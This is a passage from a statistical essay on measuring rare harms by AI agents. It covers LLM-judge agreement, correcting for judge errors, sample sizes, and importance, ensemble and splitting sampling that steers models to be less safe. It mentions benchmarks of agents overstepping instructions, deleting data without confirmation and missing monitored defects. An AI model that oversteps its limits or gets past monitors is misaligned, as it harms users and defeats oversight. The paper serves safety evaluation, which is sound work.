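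A judge's label is the right target if the question is about the agent's conduct, for example "What is the probability that a reviewer applying our deletion policy will call this a violation?" If the question is about lost files, the label is only a stand-in, just as a message leaving the sandbox was a stand-in for misuse of the data in it. To estimate losses from labels, the tester needs to know how often a loss follows each verdict, "safe" as well as "unsafe", and transcripts don't contain that information.

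### How often annotators and judges agree

Jia and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5.4, on 160 trajectories. Four students with AI backgrounds worked in two pairs, and both members of a pair labeled the same trajectories without seeing the judge's verdicts. The two members agreed on 128 of the 160 trajectories (80.0%). The judge matched 250 of the 320 individual labels (78.1%) and 109 of the 128 labels on which a pair agreed (85.2%). It therefore agreed with individual annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

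A program also logged whether the agent had called a tool that the scenario forbade. Even for rule-breaking, this log matched the verdicts that four model judges reached from the transcripts in only about 81% to 85% of cases.

Agreement was much higher in *LPS-BENCH*. Two annotators, who could not see the judge's verdicts, read 216 trajectories and agreed on 210 (97.2%). The judge, DeepSeek-R1, matched 202 of those 210 (96.2%). Having criteria written for each case probably helped the annotators. The sample was also easy in that someone guessing from the model's name alone would match the judge about 86% of the time. It contained 72 trajectories each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-8B. In the main evaluation, the judge called about 79% of Claude's runs safe, while it called about 85% of DeepSeek's and 94% of Qwen's unsafe.

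Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBOUNDARY*, had annotators score the risk of an agent's tool calls from 0 (likely severe) to 3 (none), with 2 or more counting as safe. When several people scored the same run, their scores were identical in 91.5% of comparisons. They agreed 98.6% of the time on whether the agent had misused its tools, but misuse here means mistakes such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, which may not harm anyone.

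Yang and colleagues report higher agreement between people and the model judge on tool risk, at 96.7%, but they count scores one point apart as agreement. A human score of 1 and a judge's score of 2 therefore agree, even though one of these scores means safe and the other unsafe. Yang and colleagues defend this by arguing that adjacent scores often reflect a difference over severity. Among the human annotators, however, counting adjacent scores as agreement raised the figure only from 91.5% to 91.7%, so nearly all the annotators' disagreements were at least two points wide. On this scale, a gap that wide always separates a safe score from an unsafe one.

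### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators who label at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, as with the Fleiss' kappa that Turan used for reviewers. If the students in the study by Jia and colleagues called about half the trajectories unsafe, the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$, is 50%, and their 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. The same calculation for the judge in *LPS-BENCH*, where about a third of the runs were safe, gives roughly 0.9. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports both percent agreement and kappa for rule violations in chatbot replies. Pairs of people agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76, and the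 judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71.

When harm is rare, raw agreement is almost useless for measuring whether annotators flag the same actions. Suppose two annotators each flag 10 of 1,000 actions as harmful, with no overlap. They agree on 980 actions, or 98%, but chance alone would give 98.02%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is −0.01. If they had flagged 5 of the same actions, raw agreement would rise only to 99%, while kappa would rise to 0.49.

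In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their instructions, the best model judge had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one common kind of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds, despite high raw agreement. The study attributes the low values to the rarity of the violations, which "mechanically" deflates kappa. That is only partly fair, because kappa falls below zero only when the judge and the annotators flag fewer cases in common than chance predicts. For a rare violation, chance predicts less than one such case, so a negative kappa usually means that they flagged no cases in common. A tester who wants harm labels needs to know this, and the high raw agreement hides it.

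Some kinds of harm are also hard to see in a transcript. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) had three model judges rate how far agents in a simulated city gave in to manipulation. Across 200 trajectories, the kappas between pairs of judges were only 0.13 to 0.30. The study does not treat these ratings as a substitute for human ground truth.

### What happens when a tester drops the disputed cases

Chen and colleagues left out the six trajectories on which their annotators disagreed, and the judge matched 96.2% of the remaining labels. If they had kept all 216 trajectories and compared the judge with each annotator separately, it would have matched between 93.5% and 94.9% of the labels. The effect is small because there were few disputes. With the students' labels, leaving out disputed trajectories raises the judge's agreement from 78.1% to 85.2%.

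Dropping disputed cases can also make an agent's stated probabilities look more accurate than they are. Suppose annotators agree that 40 of 100 actions are safe and 40 are unsafe, and split evenly on each of the other 20. Two agents each give the safe actions a 0% probability of harm and the unsafe ones 100%. On the disputed actions, the first agent says 100% and the second says 50%. If the tester drops the disputed actions, both agents get a perfect Brier score of 0. If the tester keeps them and scores each against the label of one annotator drawn at random, the first agent averages 0.10 and the second 0.05, because the first was overconfident on the disputed actions.

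Omitting the six disputed cases out of 216 (2.8%) can also distort the frequency of violations. If only 1% of actions are violations and annotators tend to disagree about those, leaving out the disputed 2.8% could remove most of the violations from the test.

### Disagreement over facts, rules and severity

Annotators who disagree about an old directory may be disagreeing about a fact, such as whether a backup exists. A tester can settle this by showing both annotators the backup log or by having a third person decide. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) used a third person in its study of agents that operate phones. Before the third person decided, its two experts had agreed on 85.0% of 40 deliberately borderline cases, with a kappa of 0.75.

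Other disputes concern what the rule allows. In the file-deletion scenario, a message tells the assistant to remove the largest batch. One annotator could read it as the owner's permission, and another as pressure that falls short of explicit confirmation. Both know everything that happened, so investigating the run further won't settle the dispute. Whoever wrote the rule has to clarify what it means, and the labels will depend on that clarification.

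Two annotators can nearly agree on severity and still give opposite labels. *Chain of Risk* (2026), which examines harmful text from reasoning models, scores severity from 1 to 5 and calls anything from 4 upwards unsafe, so a 3 is labelled safe and a 4 unsafe. Kappa for the unsafe label was 0.62 to 0.68 between people and 0.71 to 0.74 between people and model judges. A tester can keep the severity scores and apply the threshold afterwards, using the one given in the agent's question.

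### Whether the share of "unsafe" votes is a probability

If 3 of 10 annotators call an action unsafe, a tester might record 30% instead of choosing a single label. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues for this approach. It uses a dataset of borderline sentence pairs, each with 100 votes on whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

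They then imagined a classifier that predicts the vote shares exactly. Scored against the majority label, it has an ECE of 0.25, because it always picks the winning label but is only about 75% confident on average. An ordinary trained classifier scored better, at 0.14, and recalibration reduced that to 0.03, even though it predicts people's votes less accurately. An agent would be penalized in the same way if it gave a 30% probability of harm to actions that 3 in 10 annotators call unsafe. The majority label for all of them is "safe", so the agent would appear to overestimate harm by 30 percentage points.

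Baan and colleagues propose comparing each prediction with the vote share for the same item. For a yes-or-no label, their strictest measure is the absolute difference between the two. They call it a proper scoring rule, which it is if the tester knows the true share. With few votes, it can favor a less accurate prediction, as absolute error did earlier. If 10% of all possible annotators would call an action unsafe and the tester asks three, an agent that says 0% has an expected error of 0.10, while one that correctly says 10% has an expected error of 0.15. Squared differences avoid this problem. Baan and colleagues stress that the method needs many votes per item. Even 100 votes leave a standard error of 3 percentage points around a share of 10%.

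The share of "unsafe" votes estimates how likely a randomly chosen annotator is to object to an action. This is useful to a company that sends actions to similar reviewers, but it is not the probability of harm. Suppose ten annotators all think there is a 20% chance that somebody needs the files in a directory that an agent deleted. If they are asked whether the deletion was safe, all ten may say yes, and the share of "unsafe" votes is 0%. If they are asked whether it broke the rule on confirmation, all ten say yes, and the share is 100%.

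Vote shares come closest to a probability of harm when annotators disagree about a fact, such as whether a backup exists, because they are then guessing at something with a true answer. But the share who guess "no backup" need not equal the frequency of missing backups. The tester could ask the annotators for probabilities directly, but those forecasts would also need to be checked against outcomes.

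### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose each action either ends in harm or doesn't, and the judge sometimes gets it wrong. The judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful actions that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless actions that it clears. If 1% of 10,000 actions end in harm, a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% will, on average, flag 80 of the 100 harmful actions and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

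| | Actions | Flagged as harmful | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm followed | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| No harm followed | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |
| All | 10,000 | 575 | 9,425 |

The judge flags 575 of the 10,000 actions, or 5.75%, but only 80 of the flagged actions (14%) did any harm. An agent that correctly gives every action a 1% probability of harm therefore appears to underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly six. A developer who recalibrated the agent on these labels would train it to give 5.75% instead.

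The judge's errors lower measured discrimination even more. If an agent knew which 100 actions would end in harm and ranked them above all the others, its AUROC would be 1 on the true outcomes but 0.57 on the judge's labels, barely better than guessing. This is because 495 of the 575 actions labeled harmful are harmless ones that the agent correctly ranked low. The calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are random. If they fall on actions that only look dangerous, an agent that makes the same mistakes will score better than one that knows the truth, as when the agent and emulator run on the same model.

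The error changes direction as harm becomes more common. For a perfectly calibrated agent, the judge's labels would give these frequencies:

| Stated probability, equal to the true frequency | Share the judge flags | How the agent appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.75% | Too optimistic |
| 10% | 12.5% | Too optimistic |
| 20% | 20% | Calibrated |
| 50% | 42.5% | Too pessimistic |
| 80% | 65% | Too pessimistic |

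*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two kinds of mistake cancel only when the frequency of harm equals the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates. Here that is $0.05/(0.05+0.20)=20\%$. Almost every harm a tester cares about will be rarer than that.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Let $\pi$ be the true frequency of harm, $r$ the share of actions that the judge flags, $s_e$ its sensitivity and $s_p$ its specificity. The flagged actions are the harmful ones that it catches and the harmless ones that it wrongly flags:

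$$r=s_e\,\pi+(1-s_p)(1-\pi).$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that Lee and colleagues apply to model judges:

$$\hat\pi=\frac{r+s_p-1}{s_e+s_p-1}.$$

In the example, this is $(0.0575+0.95-1)/(0.80+0.95-1)=0.0075/0.75=1\%$, the true frequency. The formula requires a judge that flags harmful actions more often than harmless ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the judge flags both at nearly the same rate.

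At low frequencies the numerator is the bigger problem. The tester can only estimate $s_e$ and $s_p$ from cases with known outcomes. The next table holds the judge fixed and varies only those estimates.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected frequency of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | −0.3% |
| 80% | 95% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 96% | 2.3% |
| 70% | 95% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 95% | 0.9% |

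An error of ten points in the sensitivity barely changes the answer, but an error of one point in the specificity either more than doubles it or makes it negative.

Corrected rates are sometimes negative in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated its judge's specificity on one dataset from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected the rates from a model that decides whether two comments on a scientific paper make the same point. The model was right on 91 of 94 pairs that made different points, so its estimated false-alarm rate is 3.2%, and the study sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the model flags a smaller share of pairs than that. But three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. A harm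 rate set to zero this way would look like evidence of safety when it only reflects the tester's uncertainty about the judge's error rate.

The formula also can't correct for a judge that flags nothing, because with $r=0$ the corrected rate is zero or less whatever the error rates are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a case, in which the judge monitoring a company's transaction agent flagged none of a batch of conversations and human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

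Another difficulty is choosing the cases with known outcomes that are used to measure the judge. According to Lee and colleagues, an advantage of the formula is that these cases can contain a different share of harm from the cases under test, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Testers could therefore measure the judge on a set that is half harmful. But the harmless cases in such a set may be easier to recognize than those in ordinary work. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of the harmless cases in the set but 5% of real harmless actions, the corrected frequency is 4.8% when the true frequency is 1%. The error rates can also differ between actions to which the agent gives a 1% probability of harm and those to which it gives 30%.

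Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth. This is reasonable for judging whether conduct broke a rule, if somebody has the authority to settle disputes, but risky for judging whether it did harm. If the students who agreed 80% of the time made independent mistakes and were equally accurate, each was right about 89% of the time. When 1% of actions do harm, only about 7% of the actions that such an annotator labeled harmful would actually be harmful. The tester therefore has to measure the judge's errors on cases where somebody has checked what happened.

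How many such cases the tester needs follows from the variance that Lee and colleagues derive. If the judge has labeled so many actions that its flagged share is practically exact, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful actions with known outcomes,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\pi)\approx\frac{(1-\pi)^2\,s_p(1-s_p)/m_0+\pi^2\,s_e(1-s_e)/m_1}{(s_e+s_p-1)^2}.$$

To estimate a harm frequency of 1% to within half a percentage point, the tester has to know the judge's specificity to within about 0.4 points. With 95% confidence, that takes about 12,700 harmless actions with known outcomes, while 100 harmful ones are enough for the sensitivity. But following up about 1,500 randomly chosen actions would estimate the 1% equally well without a judge.

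A tester who has followed up a random sample can still use the judge's labels to make the estimate more precise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a version of the prediction-powered estimate from the last section that weights the judge's labels by how informative they are. With this judge, it would reduce the variance by about 10%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would need fewer known outcomes than the random sample only if the judge wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.6% of harmless actions, a rate below the frequency of the harm itself.

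## Harms too rare to count

Following up 1,500 actions is enough to estimate the rate of a harm that happens 1% of the time. The harms that worry people most, such as an agent wiping a company's main database, should be much rarer, and the number of runs a tester needs grows in proportion to their rarity.

If each run ends in harm with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that $n$ runs all end without harm is

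$$(1-q)^n\approx e^{-nq}.$$

If each run independently causes harm with probability $q$, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ runs falls to 5% when $nq$ is about 3. After $n$ clean runs, a tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about $3/n$, so claiming a rate under 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. Estimating the rate takes more runs. A count of $k$ harms has a standard error of about $\sqrt k$, so its 95% margin is about $2/\sqrt k$ of the count, or about half the count at 15 harms.

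| Harm rate | Clean runs needed to claim a lower rate | Runs needed to estimate the rate to within half its value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 15 million |

The middle column is optimistic because an agent that is safe enough can still fail the test. If the true rate of harm is 5 in 10,000, there is only a 22% chance that all 3,000 runs end without harm. If one run causes harm, the tester needs about 4,700 runs in total to make the same claim.

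The runs also have to be independent. Suppose a harm can arise in only one task in 50. A tester who picks 30 tasks at random and runs each 100 times has 3,000 runs, but there is a 55% chance that the harm can't arise in any of the 30 tasks. A calibration test also needs this many actions for each stated probability. If the agent states 0.1% for one action in 20, collecting 3,000 such actions takes 60,000 actions in total.

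### What the scores register

Suppose harm follows one action in 1,000, and an agent says 1 in 10,000 every time. Its expected Brier score is worse than that of an agent with the right number by $(0.001-0.0001)^2$, or about 8 in ten million. On the logarithmic score the difference is

$$0.001\,\ln\frac{0.001}{0.0001}+0.999\,\ln\frac{0.999}{0.9999}\approx 0.0014\text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of a score that uses natural logarithms. A tester comparing two agents by their average scores would need about 19,000 actions before the expected difference in Brier scores exceeded its own 95% margin, and about 10,000 with the logarithmic score.

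Counting harms is quicker if the tester only wants to know whether the agent's stated probability is too low. If the agent states 1 in 10,000 and the true rate is 1 in 1,000, three or more harms in 5,000 actions would happen 88% of the time, compared with 1.4% if the stated rate were correct.

Binned calibration error is almost uninformative here, even when no errors cancel within a bin. This agent's error of 0.0009 looks excellent, although its stated probability is wrong by a factor of ten. The measure can also favour the wrong agent. A test of 1,000 actions has a 37% chance of containing no harm. In that case, the agent that says 1 in 10,000 gets a calibration error of 0.0001, while the agent that correctly says 1 in 1,000 gets a worse score of 0.001.

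### Penalising underestimates more

The usual scores penalise overestimates of rare harms more than underestimates. When the true probability is 1 in 1,000, stating 1 in 100 adds 100 times as much expected penalty under the Brier score as stating 1 in 10,000, and 4.8 times as much under the logarithmic score. An agent still gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, but when all the agents in a test are wrong, these scores favour those that underestimate.

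In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, argued that testers should be able to set this balance. Underestimates can hide real failures, while overestimates cause false alarms and waste auditing effort. For a true probability $q$ and an estimate $p$, their loss is

$$B(q\mid p)=\int_q^p (t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, whereas the logarithmic score can become infinite. Setting the exponent $\alpha$ to 0 and dropping $\varepsilon$ gives squared error. For small probabilities, the logarithmic score behaves like this loss with $\alpha=1$.

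| Loss | Costlier mistake when the truth is 1 in 1,000 | Cost relative to the other mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score ($\alpha=0$) | Saying 1 in 100 | 100 times |
| Logarithmic score (close to $\alpha=1$) | Saying 1 in 100 | 4.8 times |
| $\alpha=1.5$ | Neither | Equal |
| $\alpha=2$ | Saying 1 in 10,000 | 4.8 times |

Parulekar and Liu suggest a high $\alpha$, which penalizes underestimates more heavily, for audits of catastrophic risk and a more balanced one where false alarms are a serious problem. The choice of $\alpha$ can change which estimator has the lower loss. Of the two they compared, the less biased one had the lower loss at $\alpha=1.5$ on two of three small models and tied on the third. At $\alpha=2$, the other had the lower loss because it tended to overestimate.

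They also weight each event by a power of its true probability, so that a tenfold error counts about the same at 1 in 100,000 as at 1 in a billion. A tester with only a handful of harms doesn't know the true probability and so can't apply these weights, but could still use the unweighted loss on outcome labels.

### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Repeating an action from a saved state shows how much of the risk comes from the agent's randomness. Several methods can estimate this part of the risk with fewer samples than plain repetition needs.

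Importance sampling draws outputs from a version of the model that misbehaves more often and then corrects for the difference. With $P(x)$ for the probability that the original model produces output $x$, $Q(x)$ for the probability under the less safe version, and $h(x)=1$ if a judge calls the output harmful and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ outputs is

$$\hat q=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

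Suppose the original model produces a harmful output 1 time in 10,000, and the less safe version makes each harmful output 1,000 times more likely. Of 1,000 outputs from the less safe version, about 100 will be harmful, each with a weight of $1/1{,}000$. The estimated probability of harm is $100\times0.001/1{,}000$, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 10% of that. Plain sampling would need about a million outputs for the same precision.

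Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, published this approach for language models in April. They need the model's weights, a set of prompts, and a judge. The procedure has four steps:

1. Average the model's internal activations over unsafe examples and over safe ones, and take the difference. Adding a multiple of this difference while the model writes makes it less safe.
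2. Keep the result close to the original model by blending the two models' word probabilities, and by handing over to the original after a certain number of words.
3. Choose the strength, the blend and the handover point that should give the most precise estimates, using a tenth of the prompts.
4. Draw 1,000 outputs per prompt from this version and compute the weighted average.

The test used 313 harmful requests and five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once with its most likely words. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For most requests, the estimates from 1,000 samples agreed with the frequencies of harmful answers among the 10,000.

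This check is weakest for rare harms, where the method would be most useful. It leaves out every request that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 tries. If a request produced exactly one, the 95% interval for its true probability runs from 2.5 to 560 in a million. The method also gives estimates too small to check by plain sampling, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request for ways to demean somebody because of their gender. Among 25 harmless-looking rewordings of that request, the highest estimate was 1.5 in 1,000. So an estimate for one exact wording is a poor guide to the risk when people ask for the same thing in their own words.

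### When the less safe version misses a way to do harm

An agent might destroy a database by running a delete command or by restoring an old copy over it. Suppose the original model runs the delete command 6 times in 100,000 and restores the old copy 4 times in 100,000, for a total of 1 in 10,000. The less safe version uses the delete command in 30% of its runs but restores the old copy no more often than the original does.

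With 1,000 runs, the tester sees about 300 deletions, each with a weight of 0.0002, and estimates 6 in 100,000. The estimate appears precise, with a standard error of 5%. In about 4% of tests, a restored copy turns up among the 1,000 runs. Its weight is 1, so the estimate jumps to about 1.06 in 1,000, more than ten times too high. The method is unbiased, so its estimates average out to the right answer over many tests. But nearly every test gives an estimate that is 40% too low, and the tester can't detect the error from the samples.

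In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) build the less safe version by training the model's weights towards a signal that tends to accompany the event. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, the signal could be the delete command alone. They warn that a signal that misses part of the event can leave whole paths uncovered, which they call under-coverage, and that a tester can't use the observed importance weights to confirm that unseen paths are covered.

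The test used over 300 text events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, with independently estimated reference probabilities. On GPT-2 Small, a very small model, 128 samples were enough to estimate the probability of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, but the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. That is still far better than plain sampling, which would almost always return zero with so few samples.

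For an agent, the weight in either method compares the probability of a whole trajectory under the two versions of the model. Both versions face the same environment, so the environment's probabilities cancel, and the tester needs only the probabilities each version gives to the text the model wrote. But these multiply over the run. If the less safe version makes each of 50 steps 10% more likely, the weight changes by a factor of 117, and small differences between runs can make the weights very uneven. The tester also needs a sandbox for the harmful runs. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies and leave multi-turn use to future work.

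### Copying the runs that look dangerous

Weighted ensemble sampling uses only the original model and spends more effort on runs that seem to be heading for harm. Suppose a tester starts 100 runs of an agent, each with a weight of 1/100, and pauses them halfway. In two runs, the agent has opened the database's administration tool, and in the other 98 it has not. The tester then continues 50 copies from each group. Each copy in the small group gets a weight of $0.02/50=0.0004$, and each copy in the large group gets $0.98/50=0.0196$, so each group keeps its total weight. If 10 copies in the small group and none in the large group end in harm, the estimated probability of harm is $10\times0.0004=0.4\%$.

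Liu, Didier and colleagues applied this method to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (October 2026), pausing the model several times while it wrote. They show that the estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups. Early in the text, they group partial outputs by the model's internal activations, which may indicate where the text is heading before the words do. Later, they group them by the judge's score.

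For one story prompt, about a million plain samples gave an estimated chance of a toxic continuation of 1.24 in 100,000. With 14,336 samples, the best weighted ensemble averaged 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 repetitions, but a typical repetition was off by 2 in 100,000, more than the probability itself. By the study's measure, this is about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by the judge's score alone was less than half as efficient as plain sampling, and random grouping was even worse. A bad choice of groups therefore leaves the estimate unbiased but can make it less precise than plain sampling.

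Estimates based on activations can reuse the same samples if the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for toxicity after sampling, which raised the true rate for one prompt from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. Their estimates stayed within about 2% of the reference. The method of Angell and colleagues, aimed at the original threshold, was 3% off before the change and 58% off after it. This matters because people often decide what counts as severe harm only after they have seen cases.

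Splitting methods divide a rare event into levels that are each fairly likely. If an event has a probability of 1 in 100,000, a tester could define five levels, each reached by a tenth of the samples that reached the one before. At every level, the tester discards samples that fall short, copies the others and varies the copies slightly. The tester then estimates the event's probability by multiplying the shares of samples that reached each level. In the ideal case, 1,000 samples per level give a relative standard error of 21%. Plain sampling would need about 2.2 million samples for the same precision.

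Parulekar and Liu's estimator applies this splitting to a model's internal activations instead of its text. The event is that a particular word becomes the model's top choice, and the levels measure how close that word is to the top. Their reference frequencies came from about 4.3 billion random inputs, but an event with a probability of 1 in a billion occurs only about four times in that many inputs, so the reference itself has an error of nearly 50%. Their method avoided many of the zero estimates that searches over inputs produced. However, the statistical model they fit to ordinary activations can be wrong in the tails, and some extreme activations may not correspond to any possible text. They tested models with one to four layers, far smaller than any that runs an agent.

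### Extrapolating from the largest probabilities

A tester may also want to know about the worst case among 100,000 actions after testing only 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability that each tested prompt elicits the behaviour, and study how the largest of these probabilities grow with the number of prompts. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about maxima, suggests that for large $n$

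$$-\ln\bigl(-\ln Q(n)\bigr)\approx a\ln n+b.$$

The method fits a line to the ten largest probabilities and extends it. For a simplified example with two points, suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. If $Q$ is the probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, then $-\ln Q$ falls from 9.21 to 6.91, so it is multiplied by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in $n$. Extending the line gives a $Q$ of 0.56% for one prompt in 10,000 and 2.1% for one in 100,000.

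A test of the method used generated prompts asking for dangerous chemical and biological information. The method forecast the largest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 of these prompts from a separate sample of 100 to 1,000, and the forecast was then compared with the measured value. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities.

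For most experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the harmful information, because that takes a single pass through the model. The same information worded differently would not count. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful answer, and their estimates could replace these inputs. They tried this on 7,725 reworded requests, and estimates from 30% of the requests closely predicted the largest probabilities among the rest.

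The extrapolation assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. If the agent gets access to a new tool, the ten largest probabilities from the earlier tests don't measure the risk from that tool. The forecast also covers a large set of actions, so a tester can compare it with the agent's stated probability of harm for that set, but not with its stated probability for a single deletion.

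### From an output to a harm

All these methods estimate how often a model produces a certain output. To get the probability of harm, the tester still has to multiply that rate by the chance that the output leads to harm, which may be far less certain. Importance sampling might show, to within 20%, that an agent runs an unwanted delete command 1 time in 10,000. But if anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 of those commands could destroy something somebody needs, the probability of harm is still uncertain by a factor of 100.

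Frequencies also depend on which prompts the tester uses. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, 2026) apply a splitting method to prompts, using only the model's replies. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write excessively long answers. They draw the prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and warn that the results don't estimate how common the behaviour is in actual use.

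The judge's false alarms can easily outnumber rare harmful outputs, and importance sampling doesn't remove these errors. If a judge flags 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs, the weighted estimate will settle near 1 in 1,000 even when the true rate is 1 in a million.

### Multiplying the steps

Another way to estimate a rare harm is to split the path to it into steps that are common enough to test, and multiply their probabilities. Suppose an agent deletes a directory without asking in 1 of 50 tasks, 1 in 10 directories has no backup, and somebody needs 1 in 10 directories. The estimated rate of harm is then 2 in 10,000 tasks, and a few hundred observations of each step would give a rough estimate of its probability.

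The product is only right if each probability is conditional on the steps before it. People may skip backups for directories they are still working in. If somebody needs 40% of the directories without a backup, the correct product is 8 in 10,000, four times the result of using the 1 in 10 figure for all directories. Tests of the later steps have to start from a state in which the earlier ones have happened. If the tester builds this state by hand, it may differ from the states the agent reaches by itself.

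A product of step probabilities also covers only one route to the harm. An agent that never deletes a directory could destroy the same files by overwriting them or by filling the disk. If a tester checks only deletion, the estimated probability of harm will be too low even when the probability for each step is right.

Yang and colleagues criticise methods that advance through intermediate stages for a related reason. A tester can clearly tell whether an agent deleted important data, but has no natural way to measure how close a run is to doing so. The ideal measure would be the chance that harm eventually follows from the current point, but at the start of the run this is the number the tester wants to find. Training a model to predict it from recorded runs doesn't help much, because so few runs end in harm.

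When nobody can test the steps, experts can estimate them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues do this for risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They divide a scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. They first estimate these values for attacks without AI assistance. Experts then judge how far a given benchmark result should shift the values, and language models can also make these estimates. Each estimate has a most likely value and a range. A computer repeatedly draws a value from each range and multiplies them, which gives a distribution for the total harm.

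Carrying a range for each number through the calculation keeps the uncertainty visible. Suppose an estimate multiplies three numbers, each of which could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 7. If the experts share a mistaken view of the attackers, all three numbers could be off in the same direction, and the product could be wrong by a factor of 27. Murray and colleagues note that assigning probabilities to safety arguments often relies on doubtful independence assumptions, and that high confidence in the overall claim requires extremely high confidence in every part. They think propagating ranges eases the problem, but ranges can't correct for a missing step.

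They also say that such models are hard to validate because data on actual harm is scarce. A modelled figure is therefore another forecast, and as with an emulator, an agent that agrees with it may just be making the same mistakes. Disagreement is more useful because the tester can compare the two step by step to see where they differ.

### Upper bounds instead of frequencies

A company deciding whether to block an action may not need the exact probability of harm, only assurance that it is below some level. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, show how to derive an upper bound from a set of competing theories about the world. Each theory has a plausibility, which starts from a prior weight and changes with the data $D$ according to Bayes' rule, and each gives its own probability of harm for an action in context $x$. The method picks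 the theory $\tilde\tau$ for which the product of the two is largest:

$$\tilde\tau=\arg\max_{\tau}\;P(\tau\mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau,D).$$

The harm probability under this cautious but plausible theory is the bound. The theories below are invented.

| Theory about the old directory | Plausibility | Harm probability if the theory is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | 90% | 1% | 0.009 |
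| A team keeps its archive there | 9% | 40% | 0.036 |
| It holds the only copy of current records | 1% | 90% | 0.009 |

The second theory has the largest product, so the bound is 40%, compared with a plausibility-weighted average of 5.4%. The bound holds if either of the first two theories is true, but not if the third is.

More data fixes this. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory and $f(\tau)$ the harm probability under theory $\tau$. Once the true theory has become the most plausible one,

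$$P(\tau^*\mid D)\,f(\tau^*)\;\le\;P(\tilde\tau\mid D)\,f(\tilde\tau)\;\le\;P(\tau^*\mid D)\,f(\tilde\tau).$$

The first inequality holds because $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product, and the second because no theory is more plausible than the true one. Dividing by $P(\tau^*\mid D)$ gives $f(\tau^*)\le f(\tilde\tau)$, so the true harm probability is at most the bound. Bengio and colleagues prove that with independent observations from a fixed source, the true theory always eventually becomes at least as plausible as any other, but the proof doesn't give the number of observations needed.

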